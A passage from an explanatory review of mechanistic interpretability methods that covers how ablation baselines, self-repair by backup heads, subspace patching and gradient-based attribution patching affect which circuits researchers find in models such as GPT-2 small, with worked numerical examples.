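The argument for a shared input is one case of a broader argument that the best baseline keeps a network in states it could reach in normal use. Mueller, Geiger and colleagues note that several researchers favour counterfactual inputs because these only give a component values that it would actually take. Constants and noise do not guarantee this.

Zhang and Nanda provide some evidence that the choice of baseline matters. On normal sentences, the name-mover heads in GPT-2 small give the correct name an average of 0.58 of their attention. Changing the second "John" to "Mary" makes the two names exchange roles but otherwise leaves the attention pattern the same. When noise corrupts that word instead, the attention splits almost evenly, with 0.26 for one name and 0.21 for the other. Restoring the values of the heads that normally direct the name movers'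 attention recovers 49% of the logit difference after noise, compared with 104% after the swap. Noise also made one duplicate-token head appear harmful, although Wang and colleagues had found that it helps.

Noise can also affect where a fact seems to be stored. Zhang and Nanda tested GPT-2 XL, a larger model, on 145 pairs of prompts such as "The Eiffel Tower is in" and "The Colosseum is in". With noise, the effect of restoring MLPs peaked clearly around layer 16. Earlier researchers had taken this peak as a sign that the model recalls facts there. It was two to five times as high as with matched prompts, where it hardly stood out. Zhang and Nanda don't claim that the peak is an illusion, and they describe their evidence about abnormal states as tentative. On some arithmetic tasks in another model, matched prompts gave the more concentrated result.

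However, values that are each natural can combine into an unnatural state. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (Grant, Han and colleagues, 2025) gives a geometric proof. Suppose a network's normal activations at some layer are pairs of numbers that lie on or inside a circle of radius 1 centred on (0, 0). Patching the first number from (1, 0) into (0, 1), both of which are normal, gives (1, 1), which is about 1.41 from the centre and therefore outside the circle.

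Grant and colleagues call such a departure harmless if later computations ignore it, and pernicious if it activates pathways that normally do nothing. Whether it is harmless or pernicious can depend on what the researcher claims. A matched counterfactual input reduces the risk in path patching but can't remove it, because the method combines signals from two inputs by design.

### Optimal ablation

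Li and Janson (2024), in *Optimal ablation for interpretability*, make the most explicit case for a single correct baseline. They say that measuring a component's importance means finding the best performance the model could achieve without it. Replacing a component's value can reduce performance in two ways. Deletion removes information about the input, and this is the effect the researcher wants to measure. Spoofing inserts misleading information, which makes the component appear more important than it is.

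Miller and colleagues found a clear case of what Li and Janson call spoofing when they tested whether a model could name which of three sports a famous athlete plays. When they replaced everything with averages, the model was right about a third of the time, as expected from guessing. When they used values from an athlete in a different sport, it was never right, because those values supplied a wrong answer as well as removing the right one.

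Optimal ablation replaces the component's value with the constant that leaves the model's output, on average over the task, as close as possible to the original:

a* = the value of a that minimises the mean of loss(output with the component set to a, normal output)

Li and Janson prove that no replacement does less damage than the constant a* unless it depends on the current input. A random replacement's average damage is an average over the constants it might take, and none of those does less damage than a*. Li and Janson therefore attribute any damage beyond that of a* to spoofing.

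For example, suppose an activation is 2 on half of the inputs and 6 on the rest, and a later component outputs the amount by which the activation exceeds 3, or 0 if it doesn't. The component's normal outputs are 0 and 3.

| Replacement | Output | Mean squared error | Mean absolute error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero | 0 | 4.5 | 1.5 |
| Resampled (2 or 6) | 0 or 3 | 4.5 | 1.5 |
| Mean (4) | 1 | 2.5 | 1.5 |
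| Optimal for squared error (4.5) | 1.5 | 2.25 | 1.5 |

Under squared error, the best constant is 4.5, and half of the damage from replacing the activation with zero is spoofing. Under absolute error, all four replacements do equally well and there is no spoofing. The answer therefore depends on how the researcher measures damage, and several constants may tie even under a single measure. The activation also never takes the value 4.5, and advocates of counterfactual inputs object to artificial baselines for this reason.

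The choice of baseline makes a large difference in practice. Li and Janson ablated the attention heads and MLPs of GPT-2 small one at a time on the indirect object task. For the median component, optimal ablation did 11% as much damage as zero ablation, 18% as much as resampling, 33% as much as mean ablation and 89% as much as a matched counterfactual. Its ranking of components was also the closest to the counterfactual's, with a rank correlation of 0.91, compared with 0.59 for zero ablation.

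The baseline also affects whether the circuit that Wang and colleagues found looks good. Under optimal ablation, the best circuit of the same size that Li and Janson could find had 29% less error than that circuit. Under the other baselines they tested, they found smaller circuits with 84% to 85% less error. They argue that the smaller gap supports optimal ablation, since a circuit based on a careful study of the mechanism probably contains the important components. Their argument is reasonable but not conclusive, because Wang and colleagues found the circuit through searches that used particular baselines.

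When researchers apply optimal ablation to a whole circuit, a component has no single best constant, because the best value depends on which other components they ablate. Li and Janson also fit the constants to make the circuit perform well, so some of its performance could come from the fitting rather than from its components.

Li and Janson also criticise matched counterfactuals because designing suitable pairs takes human judgement and may be impossible for some tasks. The replacement also comes from an input that resembles the original, so it may reveal useful information about the original. But someone who wants to know how the model distinguishes Merkel from Biden needs the two inputs to be alike in every other way, so the information they share is supposed to remain.

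### Different baselines, different questions

In most of these disagreements, neither baseline has to be wrong. Zeroing Yavuz's neurons tests whether the model needs them, while swapping in values from other questions tests whether they carry the particular answer. *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation* (Méloux, Portet and Peyrard, 2025) similarly notes that in activation patching generally, a component's importance score depends on both the reference and the counterfactual input, so it is not a fixed property of the component. The same is true of gradient methods that estimate an effect by averaging over points between the two inputs.

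This reply has limits. The score of the 26-head circuit changed with the number of sentences averaged to make the baseline, although researchers aren't asking about that number. Noise can also disrupt a mechanism when the researcher meant only to withhold information from it. *Every Ablation Is a Dose* (2026) places ablations on a single scale of strength, so some baselines may differ only in how strongly they perturb the network.

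Some results hold across several baselines. *Function Induction and Task Generalization* (2025) studied a model that had learned from examples in its prompt to add one to every sum. Disabling the relevant heads made the model give the ordinary sum every time, whether the replacement values were zeros, averages or specific to each problem. *Induction Meets Biology* (2026) compared four kinds of counterfactual input in a model of protein sequences and concluded that the choice affected the circuit's size more than its mechanism.

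How much the baseline matters can also depend on the analysis. *Conditional Co-Ablation* (2026) tested how well two rankings of heads identified the known backup heads in GPT-2 small, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Ranking heads by the effect of ablating each one alone scored between 0.60 and 0.75, depending on the baseline. A ranking that took other ablations into account scored between 0.94 and 0.97 across the four baselines tested.

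It is hard to predict which circuits will still score well when the baseline changes. *Circuit Condensation* (2026) identified circuits for completing code documentation, using counterfactual values for everything outside the circuit. When averages replaced those values, a 512-edge circuit in one Llama model still scored 0.92, but a circuit of the same size in a larger Llama model scored 0.00.

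## What happens when the rest of the network reacts to an intervention?

The baseline determines what replaces a component's output. Later components receive this replacement as part of their input, so their outputs can change too, sometimes in ways that offset the damage. A small drop after an ablation may therefore mean that the component did little, or that it did a lot and later components compensated for its loss. Researchers call this compensation self-repair.

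### Backup heads in GPT-2 small

Wang and colleagues found self-repair while checking whether they had missed any name movers. When they ablated all three known name movers at once, the logit difference fell by only 5%. They then repeated path patching on the ablated network and found that other heads had become the main direct contributors. They classified eight of these as backup name movers. To choose them, they used a 2% threshold, which they describe as arbitrary, and excluded heads that already belonged to another group.

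Before the ablation, four of the eight heads behaved much like name movers, two attended equally to both names and copied both, and two attended mainly to the wrong name. After the ablation, both negative name movers also suppressed the right name less, and one of them, head 10.7, began to promote it.

Wang and colleagues chose the eight backup heads by the size of their effect after the ablation, not by how much it had grown, so a head could be called a "backup" without having taken on a new role. Two of the eight, 9.0 and 9.7, are in layer 9, and the name movers are in layers 9 and 10, so ablating the name movers can't change what these two heads output. The 26-head circuit combines 18 heads found in tests on the intact network with eight found in tests on the ablated one.

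Wang and colleagues suspected that the cause was dropout, a training technique that randomly disables parts of a network so that it learns not to depend on any one of them.

### The Hydra effect

McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023), in *The Hydra Effect*, found the same behaviour in a model with 7 billion parameters that had never been trained with dropout, so dropout can't be the general explanation. They used 1,209 prompts that ask for a fact, such as which sport Honus Wagner played, and measured the importance of each layer in two ways:

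- The direct effect is what the layer's own output adds to the score of the model's top answer, with all other outputs held constant.
- The total effect is the change in that score when the layer's output is replaced with its output on another prompt and everything later can respond.

McGrath and colleagues found that the total effect of ablating a layer was smaller than its direct effect for most prompts and layers. They had expected it to be at least as large, because an ablation removes the layer's direct contribution and may also disrupt the layers that rely on it. In one example, ablating the attention heads of layer 18 made those of layer 20 contribute more. They named this compensation the Hydra effect. Late MLPs, which normally lower the top answer's score, also lowered it less after the ablation.

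In the middle layers, the two responses together restored about 70% of the lost score. The MLPs' share grew with depth, and at layer 23 of 32 they accounted for almost all of the response. At that layer, the size of the direct effect explained 92% of the variation in the response. But McGrath and colleagues ablated whole layers, so their results don't show which heads or neurons were responsible.

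### Repairing a single head

Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, ablated one head at a time on ordinary text in several families of models. They define

self-repair = change in the correct token's logit − change in the head's direct effect

If a head directly adds 0.5 to the logit and ablating it lowers the logit by only 0.2, the rest of the network has made up the other 0.3, which is the self-repair. Many heads in later layers showed self-repair, but on average it was incomplete, and it varied widely from token to token. On some tokens the model did better without the head. Rushing and Nanda concluded that self-repair is unlikely to have a single explanation and identified two mechanisms that contribute to it.

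The first is normalisation. Before computing the logits, a transformer divides the final residual stream by a measure of its size. Ablating a head usually shrinks the stream, so the model divides by a smaller number, which scales up everything that remains. Suppose the correct token's logit is 10, the head contributes 0.5 of it, and the ablation scales up the rest by 2%. The new logit is 1.02 × (10 − 0.5) = 9.69, a fall of 0.31 instead of 0.5, although no other component has changed its output. Rushing and Nanda estimate that normalisation makes up for around 30% of a head's direct effect on average across many layers, but they treat this figure as a rough guide.

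In the second mechanism, neurons partly erase what earlier components have written. If a head adds 1 to a logit and a neuron responds by subtracting 0.7, ablating the head removes both contributions and the logit falls by only 0.3. A few neurons often did much of the repair, but which ones did so varied with the text. In Llama-7B, the top neuron made up for 10% of one head's direct effect in over 40% of the cases tested. In a smaller model, no neuron was among the top ten on more than 16% of tokens.

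Rushing and Nanda write that it becomes unclear what a component's "true effect" is when the rest of the network reacts to an ablation. They think the problem is manageable for finding circuits, because a few components matter far more than the rest and will stand out even if ablation underestimates their effects. Components near the threshold are more likely to be wrongly included or left out.

### Frozen or free to respond

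McGrath and colleagues use two toy networks to show how different mechanisms can look the same under ablation. In their networks, the later component compensates completely. The table instead uses 70% compensation and a head P that adds 1 to the score.

| | Later component opposes P | Later component backs up P |
|---|---|---|
| Output of the later component | −0.7 × P | 0 if P is intact, 0.7 if P is ablated |
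| Intact score | 1 − 0.7 = 0.3 | 1 + 0 = 1 |
| Score with P ablated, later component responds | 0 + 0 = 0 | 0 + 0.7 = 0.7 |
| Score with P ablated, later component frozen | 0 − 0.7 = −0.7 | 0 + 0 = 0 |

In both networks, ablating P lowers the score by 0.3 if the later component responds and by 1 if it is frozen at its original output. The drop of 0.3 is how much worse the network would do if P failed, and the drop of 1 is how much P's own output adds to the score, given what the other components output in the intact network. But freezing can create a state that never occurs in normal use. In the first network, for example, the later component keeps counteracting a signal that is no longer there.

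Path patching lets a researcher choose which of these effects to measure. In the first network, patching only the direct path from P to the output lowers the score by 1, patching only the path through the later component raises it by 0.7, and patching both lowers it by 0.3. In the general method of Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, each patch tests a different set of paths, and all three results are correct.

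Rushing and Nanda suggest path patching as one way to limit self-repair, but its effectiveness depends on which components are frozen. Wang and colleagues freeze only the other attention heads, so the direct effects they measure exclude compensation by those heads but include both self-repair mechanisms that Rushing and Nanda found.

Heads 10.7 and 11.10 in GPT-2 small are a real example. *Copy Suppression* (McDougall, Conmy et al., 2023) found that 10.7 mainly detects when the model is about to repeat an earlier word and lowers that word's score. Head 11.10, in the next layer, does the same, but lowers the score less if 10.7 has already lowered it. When McDougall and colleagues kept 10.7's direct effect on the output but ablated its influence through other components, the model's predictions got worse. Leaving the connection from 10.7 to 11.10 intact roughly halved the damage. Their explanation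 is that without this connection, 11.10 responds as if 10.7 had done nothing, so the word is suppressed twice.

A head's apparent importance can also depend on the state of the other heads. In *The Curse of Multiple Mediators*, Vaidyanathan, Arbour and colleagues (2026) tested head 9.9, a name mover, on 1,000 pairs of prompts. Noising it in the reference run lowered the logit difference by only 0.29 points, which ranked it 12th among the 144 heads. Denoising it in the counterfactual run raised the logit difference by 2.58 points, the largest effect of any head. They also found that noising the 26 circuit heads lowered the logit difference by 4.75 points, while noising all 144 heads lowered it by only 3.68. The heads outside the circuit help the model when the circuit is intact but push it towards the wrong name when the circuit is noised.

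### Removing the primary heads first

If a backup matters only when another head fails, ablating it in the intact network will not reveal it. *Conditional Co-Ablation* proves that a completely dormant backup can have the same activation, gradient and ablation effect in the intact network as a component that does nothing, so no score based on these measurements can distinguish the two. The paper's method therefore tests each head twice.

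1. Ablate the candidate head in the intact network and measure how much the output changes.
2. Ablate a chosen set of primary heads, such as the three name movers.
3. With these still ablated, ablate the candidate as well and measure how much further the output changes.
4. Subtract the first change from the second.

In a hypothetical example, a head whose effect grows from 0.1 to 0.6 would score 0.5, while a head with an effect of 0.8 both times would score 0. The second head is more important, but it scores 0 because its importance doesn't depend on the primary heads. The size of a change is based on the squared changes in all the logits, with more weight on tokens to which the intact model assigned higher probability, so the method can be used without knowing the right answer.

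The researchers tested the score on the eight documented backup heads in GPT-2 small. They measured its AUC, which here is the probability that it ranks a randomly chosen backup above a randomly chosen head outside those eight.

| Ranking based on | AUC |
|---|---|
| Ablating each head in the intact network | 0.60 |
| Best other measure from the intact network | 0.67 |
| Best measure taken only after removing the name movers | 0.77 |
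| Growth in effect after removing the name movers | 0.94 |

Measuring only after the removal works less well because it also picks out heads that were important all along. The method also depends on removing the right heads: removing each of 16 other sets of three heads, which did similar damage, gave an average AUC of 0.40, slightly worse than chance. But because only eight of the 141 candidates are backups, the AUC can be high even when several wrong heads rank near the top. Average precision, which penalizes such errors more heavily, was 0.56 out of a possible 1.

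The researchers then froze the backups to see how much they contributed to the repair. Ablating the name movers lowered the logit difference only from 2.57 to 2.29. Holding the eight backups at their original outputs lowered it by another 0.57. Ablating the name movers therefore lowers the logit difference by about 0.85 when these eight heads can't respond, compared with 0.28 when every head can.

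A circuit that includes the right backups should also react to losing its name movers as the full network does. Without any backups, the two reactions differed by 0.47 points. Adding the eight highest-scoring heads reduced the gap to 0.24, slightly smaller than the documented circuit's 0.30. But eight heads chosen only for their large effects after the removal reduced the gap further, to 0.18, even though ablating them changed the output quite differently from ablating the documented backups. A small gap is therefore weak evidence that a circuit contains the right backups.

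Evidence from other mechanisms is weaker. The score agreed with how much each head contributed to the repair in 11 of 12 tests on four groups of heads, but the average rank correlation was only 0.12. Researchers also have to know which primary heads to remove before they can start the search.

### Ablation as a dose

An ablation compares a component's normal output with one replacement, so it can't show whether later components respond gradually or only once the signal has largely gone. *Every Ablation Is a Dose* instead varies the size of the intervention. In its experiments, four language models with 7 to 9 billion parameters judged whether statements were true or false. Each true statement had a false counterpart that differed only in the claimed fact. In each model, one or two neurons, called the core, accounted for more than half of the effect on the verdict.

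Let a be the core's activation on the reference statement and a′ its activation on the partner. Their midpoint is m = (a + a′)/2 and their difference is Δ = a′ − a. Setting the activation to any value v is then a dose of

λ = 2(m − v) / Δ

At λ = +1 the core keeps its normal value, at λ = −1 it takes its partner's value, and at λ = 0 it is halfway between them. Suppose a is 6 and a′ is 2, so m is 4 and Δ is −4. Replacing the activation with an average of 5 gives a dose of 2(4 − 5)/(−4) = +0.5. Replacing it with zero gives 2(4 − 0)/(−4) = −2, well beyond the partner's value. The same kind of ablation can therefore be mild for one pair of inputs and extreme for another.

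At each dose, the researchers measured how much a later component contributed to the verdict, by replacing its activation with the one from the partner statement and recording how far the margin between the true and false answers fell. They propose that this contribution follows a straight line, which they call an affine law:

E(λ) = own + γλ

The first term is the component's contribution when the core favours neither answer, and it can differ between true and false statements. The slope γ is how strongly the component responds to the core. For one neuron in Gemma-2-9B on true statements, own is −0.33 and γ is −0.73, so its contribution is −1.06 in the intact network, −0.33 at the midpoint and +0.40 at the partner's value. The midpoint figure suggests that the neuron opposes whatever the core promotes, in proportion to the strength of the core's signal. Without that figure, the change from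 −1.06 to +0.40 could look like the neuron compensating for the intervention.

Of the 81 later components tested, 68 had a slope reliably different from zero. The researchers call the 52 with negative slopes counterweights and the 16 with positive slopes relays. They had chosen components that promote or suppress words related to truth and falsehood, so these proportions may not hold across the whole network.

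They also tested the law on the indirect object task in GPT-2 small, with name movers 9.6 and 9.9 as the core. Ten heads in the circuit come late enough to respond to the core. Seven followed the law, all of them counterweights, and head 10.7 had by far the steepest slope. Two others hardly responded. The last, 11.10, had a curved response, apparently because 10.7 also responded to the core and passed on its own changes. Controlling 10.7 along with the core made the response of 11.10 nearly straight.

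The law has clear limits:

- It holds only between λ = −1 and λ = +1. Beyond the partner's value, the responses level off. Even replacing 9.6 with its average gives a dose outside this range for 40% of the sentence pairs.
- The researchers fitted the lines at doses of −1, 0 and +1, and the lines then predicted the results at −0.5 and +0.5 fairly well. But curves fitted to the same three points predicted them better, so the response is smooth and nearly straight, not exactly straight.
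- The count of seven depends on the analysis. With another choice of reference input, all ten heads pass the test.

### Switched on or already responding?

*Conditional Co-Ablation* treats backups as dormant components that become active when the primary heads fail. *Every Ablation Is a Dose* treats self-repair as only apparent, because ablation releases an existing opposition. Both accounts fit a small drop after ablation, but they make different claims about the intact network.

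The table combines effects and slopes for the heads that could respond. The effects come from Vaidyanathan and colleagues, who noised each head once with the name movers intact and once with all three ablated. The slopes come from *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, where the core consisted of only two of the name movers.

| Head | Effect with name movers intact | Effect with name movers ablated | Slope γ |
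|---|---|---|---|
| 10.7 | −1.25 | +0.27 | −0.886 |
| 11.2 | −0.36 | +0.24 | −0.127 |
| 10.2 | +0.05 | +0.31 | −0.084 |
| 10.10 | Almost unchanged | Almost unchanged | −0.018 |
| 10.1 | Almost unchanged | Almost unchanged | −0.004 |

Heads 10.7 and 11.2 favour the second account, since both work against the right answer in the intact network and support it only when the name movers are removed. McDougall and colleagues attribute 39% of the self-repair on this task to the two negative name movers, 10.7 and 11.10. Head 10.2 looks more like a dormant backup, because it does almost nothing until the name movers are removed. Heads 10.10 and 10.1 hardly change, although Wang and colleagues listed both as backups.

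But a head can be inactive in the intact network and still follow the affine law. Suppose own is 0.2 and γ is −0.2. The head contributes 0 at λ = +1, 0.1 at +0.5 and 0.2 at the midpoint. After an ablation, it would appear to have switched on, but its contribution rises steadily as the core's signal falls. The name movers were suppressing it in the intact network. A true switch would stay at 0 for small reductions in the signal and then rise.

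Other evidence suggests that at least some backups are held back in this way. McDougall and colleagues calculated from the network's weights that backup heads attend less to a name when the name movers are copying it. This connection exists before any ablation. Rushing and Nanda found that the backup heads also copy names in ordinary text, and that they do so on the indirect object task if they receive the input that the name movers normally receive. According to *Conditional Co-Ablation*, the eight documented backups already made a combined direct contribution of 0.57 in the intact network, which rose to 1.68 when the name movers were removed.

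None of this rules out a true switch elsewhere. *Every Ablation Is a Dose* acknowledges that a component could have almost no connection to the core in normal use and become active only after an ablation. Finding such a switch would require testing many small doses, because a single ablation can't distinguish it from a component that responds steadily.

How to assign credit depends on which account is right. If a later component always opposes P, as in the first toy network, it contributes −0.7 to the normal output. P's contribution is then 1 if the opposition counts as a separate cause, or 0.3 if it counts as part of P's effect. If the later component is a true switch, P gets credit for the whole point in the intact network, and the backup belongs only in an explanation of what happens when P fails. A backup that P suppresses also contributes nothing to the normal output, but the suppressing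 connection is active. A full description of the intact network would have to include that connection, even though ablating the backup alone would not reveal it.

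## Do the chosen units and estimation shortcuts change which route is found?

The route researchers report can depend on which components they choose and how they estimate effects. A later head's opposition can count as a separate cause only if they treat each head as one component. They could instead divide each head into smaller parts, or treat a whole layer as one component, which would hide any opposition between its heads. Large networks also have too many components to patch each one, so researchers usually estimate most effects from gradients.

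### One network, several graphs

Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues note that the available paths depend on the exact structure of the computational graph. They therefore rewrite graphs without changing the network's output on any input. They divide an attention layer into heads, a sequence of vectors into one vector per token, or an activation into its projection onto a subspace (the part that lies along certain directions) and a remainder.

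Their two-layer network has four paths. If each layer is split into two nodes whose outputs add up to the original output, one path still skips both layers, but two now pass through f0 alone, two through f1 alone and four through both. The network then has nine paths instead of four, and 512 possible sets of paths instead of 16.

The way a layer is split into nodes also affects the attributions. In the earlier numerical example, f0 triples its input. A researcher could draw it as two nodes that compute 2x and x, or as two that compute 5x and −2x. When x is 1, the nodes' direct contributions to the output are 2 and 1 in the first graph and 5 and −2 in the second. Both graphs describe the network exactly, but only the second has a node that reduces the output.

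The architecture gives some reason to prefer certain divisions, such as attention heads, which compute their attention patterns separately. Subspaces have no such natural boundaries, because a vector can be divided into perpendicular directions in infinitely many ways.

### Dormant pathways

Researchers study subspaces because networks often seem to represent a concept as a direction in an activation, not as a single neuron. One popular method, distributed alignment search (DAS), learns a direction by training it until patching along it changes the output as intended. If v is a direction of length 1, the patch is

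patched activation = current activation + (amount along v in the other run − current amount along v) × v

Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, showed that such a patch can work through a part of the network that is normally inactive. Their toy network has three hidden neurons:

(h₁, h₂, h₃) = (x, 0, x)

output = 0 × h₁ + 2 × h₂ + 1 × h₃ = x

The signal passes through h₃. The output does not depend on h₁, and h₂ is dormant, meaning it could affect the output but is always 0. Suppose the current input is 1 and the other input is 5.

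| Patched direction | Hidden neurons | Output |
|---|---|---|
| None | (1, 0, 1) | 1 |
| h₁ | (5, 0, 1) | 1 |
| h₂ | (1, 0, 1) | 1 |
| h₃ | (1, 0, 5) | 5 |
| Equal mix of h₁ and h₂ | (3, 2, 1) | 5 |

Patching h₁ or h₂ alone doesn't change the output, but patching along a direction that mixes the two works as well as patching h₃. This is because the two runs differ in h₁, and the patch transfers part of that difference to h₂, which affects the output.

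Makelov and colleagues found a similar case in GPT-2 small. They used DAS to search the layer 8 MLP, which Wang and colleagues had not found important, for a direction that represents which of the two names comes first. Patching along the learned direction reduced the logit difference by 46.7%, although patching the whole MLP increased it by 8%. The MLP has 3,072 hidden neurons but writes only 768 numbers to the residual stream, so at least 2,304 perpendicular directions in its hidden activations can't affect its output. When Makelov and colleagues removed the part of the learned direction that lay along these directions, the reduction fell to 13.5%.

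Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, reject the word "illusion" and call such effects facts about distributed representations. They applied the same removal test to h₃, which Makelov and colleagues consider the right direction in the toy network. Patching along the remainder of h₃ gave 1.8 instead of 5, so h₃ failed the test. The 1.8 depends on leaving the remainder shorter than length 1. The same calculation gives 2.6 for the mix of h₁ and h₂, and if both remainders are rescaled to length 1, both give 5. The test therefore can't show that h₃ is the right direction in this network with either scaling.

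Wu and colleagues also object that patching the MLP direction changed GPT-2's answer only 4.2% of the time, which they interpret as a failure to find any relevant structure. But this measure doesn't count partial causes. Makelov and colleagues argue that a component that consistently removes about half of the logit difference is significant, because three such components together would change the answer. The same problem affects one of Wu and colleagues' own results. A direction learned from the whole attention output of layer 8 changed the answer as intended about 48% of the time, but directions learned from single heads never did. Heads 8.6 and 8.10 together did so less than 20% of the time, although Wang and colleagues had identified both as important.

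The deeper disagreement is about what counts as a part of the network. Makelov and colleagues acknowledge that the labels in their toy network are artificial, since rotating the axes lets the mix take the role of h₃. They also describe an equivalent interpretation, in which the MLP contains two subspaces that both carry the signal but normally cancel. They find this implausible because almost every MLP between two communicating components would have to contain such a pair. A rotation in a real transformer would also have to combine MLP neurons with the residual stream, which are separate parts of the architecture. These are reasonable grounds for preferring one description, but they don't come from the patching results.

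In *Whose Effect Is It?*, Tanyel and Ayvaz (2026) propose comparing every learned direction with a patch of the whole activation. They prove that, to a first approximation, the effects of patching perpendicular parts of an activation add up to the effect of patching all of it. A part can therefore have a larger effect than the whole only if the rest moves the output in the opposite direction. In one small model, a DAS direction just before the output had about three times the effect of replacing the entire input. Training the direction to match the total effect, instead of to maximize its own effect, removed most of the excess.

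Across six models, Tanyel and Ayvaz also found 4,630 places where patching the whole activation had no significant effect. Patching DAS directions did have a significant effect at 4,300 of them. A researcher who built a route from learned directions could easily include such places. Comparing the two effects doesn't catch every case, because in the toy network the mix of h₁ and h₂ has exactly the same effect as the whole activation.

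### Large units and small units

*How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* compares how well circuits made of large and small units describe a task. The study used five models: the base and instruction-tuned versions of Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.2 3B, and Qwen3 4B. The six tasks included addition, Boolean logic, indirect objects and multiple-choice science questions.

For each of 1,000 examples per task, the researchers estimated the importance of every unit and kept the top 10%. A task's circuit consisted of the units kept for at least half of the examples. They did this once with attention heads and whole MLPs as the units, and once with individual MLP neurons.

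| | Heads and MLPs | Neurons |
|---|---|---|
| Units per model | 234 to 1,188 | 229,376 to 350,208 |
| Median share of an example's circuit that belongs to the task's circuit | 88.6% | 3.9% |
| Extra accuracy lost by ablating a task's own circuit instead of another task's | 0.7 points | 29.4 points |

Most of the heads and MLPs in a task's circuit recur from example to example, but ablating another task's circuit does about as much damage as ablating the task's own. In Llama 3.2 3B, 17 components belonged to the circuits for all six tasks, and 14 of these were MLPs. Neuron circuits vary from example to example but are specific to their tasks. One exception was the indirect object task, where ablating the neuron circuit didn't reduce accuracy.

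In preliminary tests on Gemma 2 2B, learned features were about as specific as neurons and only slightly more consistent.

A component that recurs in every example may therefore be one that the model needs for any task. The low consistency of neurons is harder to interpret, because different examples may use different neurons, or the estimates may be too noisy to pick out the same ones each time.

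The researchers repeated the analysis with a second way of estimating importance and found the same contrast. But the choice of method changed the circuit more than the choice of task did. For the same task, the two methods' circuits of heads and MLPs had an average overlap of 0.23, while circuits that the first method found for two different tasks had an average overlap of 0.56. Overlap here is the number of shared units divided by the number in either circuit.

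### Estimating a patch from gradients

Both methods are variants of attribution patching, a shortcut that Nanda, in *Attribution Patching*, introduced because activation patching needs a separate run for every component. It assumes that the output responds to a small change in an activation along a straight line:

estimated effect = (replacement value − current value) × gradient

Attribution patching estimates the effect of patching an activation by multiplying the change in the activation by the gradient, which is the rate at which the output changes as the activation changes, with the input held fixed. For an activation with many numbers, the method adds up the products. Two forward passes and one backward pass are enough to estimate the effects of all components. Nanda calculates that this is about 30,000 times faster than patching every head at every position of a 100-token prompt in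 GPT-2 XL. Nanda recommends the method for generating hypotheses but warns that it works poorly for large activations such as the residual stream. Edge attribution patching applies the same formula to edges, using the change in the sender's output and the gradient at the receiver's input.

The estimate fails when the output has levelled off. Suppose a component supplies 6 on the reference input and −6 on the counterfactual, and the output is the sigmoid of that value. The output falls from almost 1 to almost 0, but the gradient at 6 is close to zero, so the estimated effect is too. EAP-IG (edge attribution patching with integrated gradients) reduces this problem by averaging the gradient over several points on the straight line between the two inputs.

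| Method | Estimated change in output |
|---|---|
| Gradient at the reference value | −0.03 |
| Gradient averaged over five evenly spaced points | −0.83 |
| Exact patch | −1.00 |

With more points, the average approaches the exact result in this example. The average may not approach the exact result in a network with several components, because the usual version of EAP-IG moves the whole input along the line, which changes other components too. In the earlier two-cause example, Y = 2A + B + 3AB, the gradient with respect to A is 2 + 3B, which falls from 5 to 2 along the line and averages 3.5. More points would not bring this average closer to A's effect under noising (5) or denoising (2), because EAP-IG measures a different quantity, which here equals A's Shapley value.

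### Correcting the estimates

Zhang and Wang (2026), in *When Attribution Patching Lies*, investigated where the errors of attribution patching come from. For a single number, the error is approximately

error ≈ ½ × curvature × (replacement value − current value)²

where the curvature is the rate at which the gradient itself changes. Earlier corrections used the curvature of the patched neuron's own activation function. Zhang and Wang found that the curvature of the output, measured through the whole rest of the network, was 2 to 66 times as large and almost uncorrelated with it. They calculate this larger curvature with one extra backward pass and add the missing term to the estimate. If the change is large, they divide it into steps and correct each one.

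The table shows the average error for the five heads with the largest true effects, as a percentage of the range of true effects.

| Model and task | Uncorrected | One step | Five steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, indirect object | 18.1% | 12.0% | 3.0% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, indirect object | 19.8% | 8.4% | 3.5% |
| Pythia 410M, indirect object | 22.3% | 47.5% | 18.0% |
| Gemma 2 9B, facts | 60.8% | 57.0% | 56.9% |

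The correction works very well in the first two cases, but a single step makes the third worse, and the fourth hardly improves. Estimation errors can change which heads a circuit contains. In GPT-2, head 4.11 had the seventh-largest true effect on the indirect object task, but attribution patching ranked it 27th, so a researcher who kept the top 20 heads would have missed it. The correction raised it to 12th.

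Another approach is to patch a few components exactly and use the errors in their estimates to correct the estimates for the rest. In *Correcting Attribution Patching with a Few Exact Measurements*, Zhang, Zheng and Wang (2026) found that this reduced the error on single prompts by up to 26% compared with using the same computation to exactly patch the components with the largest estimates. For effects averaged over many prompts about facts, the reduction was 75% to 79%. They caution that accurate estimates for single components don't guarantee a faithful circuit, since a circuit's components act together.

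Patching every component exactly would remove the estimation error but not the ambiguity. In the two-cause example, A would still have different effects under noising and denoising. In Makelov and colleagues' toy network, every value is exact, yet patching along two different directions gives the same output.

### How much circuits vary

Méloux and colleagues measured how much the instability of the estimates makes circuits unstable, using GPT-2 small and two versions of Llama 3.2 1B. They first used exact patching on every edge of GPT-2 small for the indirect object task. The standard deviation of an edge's effect across sentences was typically about half the size of its average effect. With edge attribution patching, the standard deviation was often larger than the average. The shortcut causes the extra variation, but the variation in the exact results is real, because the same edge matters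 more for some sentences than for others.

They then created 100 new datasets by drawing examples at random from the original one, with repeats allowed, and ran EAP-IG on each. Across three models and three tasks, pairs of the resulting circuits had an average overlap of 0.56. Two circuits of equal size with that overlap share about 72% of their edges. Paraphrasing the prompts changed the circuits less, with an average overlap of 0.80.

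Changing the settings had a larger effect. On a task where the model completes a range of years with a later year, one version of EAP-IG found a 28-edge circuit in the instruction-tuned Llama model. This circuit gave a different answer from the full model on 19% of inputs. Méloux and colleagues replaced averages with counterfactual values and combined the scores across examples by their median instead of their sum. The new circuit had ten edges and differed from the model on 20% of inputs. The reported overlap of 0.086 means the two circuits shared only three edges, although they were almost equally accurate by this measure.

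The overlap on the indirect object task was as low as 0.071, but this is weaker evidence of competing explanations because none of the circuits explained the behaviour well. They all disagreed with the full model on at least 69% of inputs. Using more examples would reduce the differences caused by resampling, but it wouldn't show which settings are right.

### Several mechanisms in one circuit

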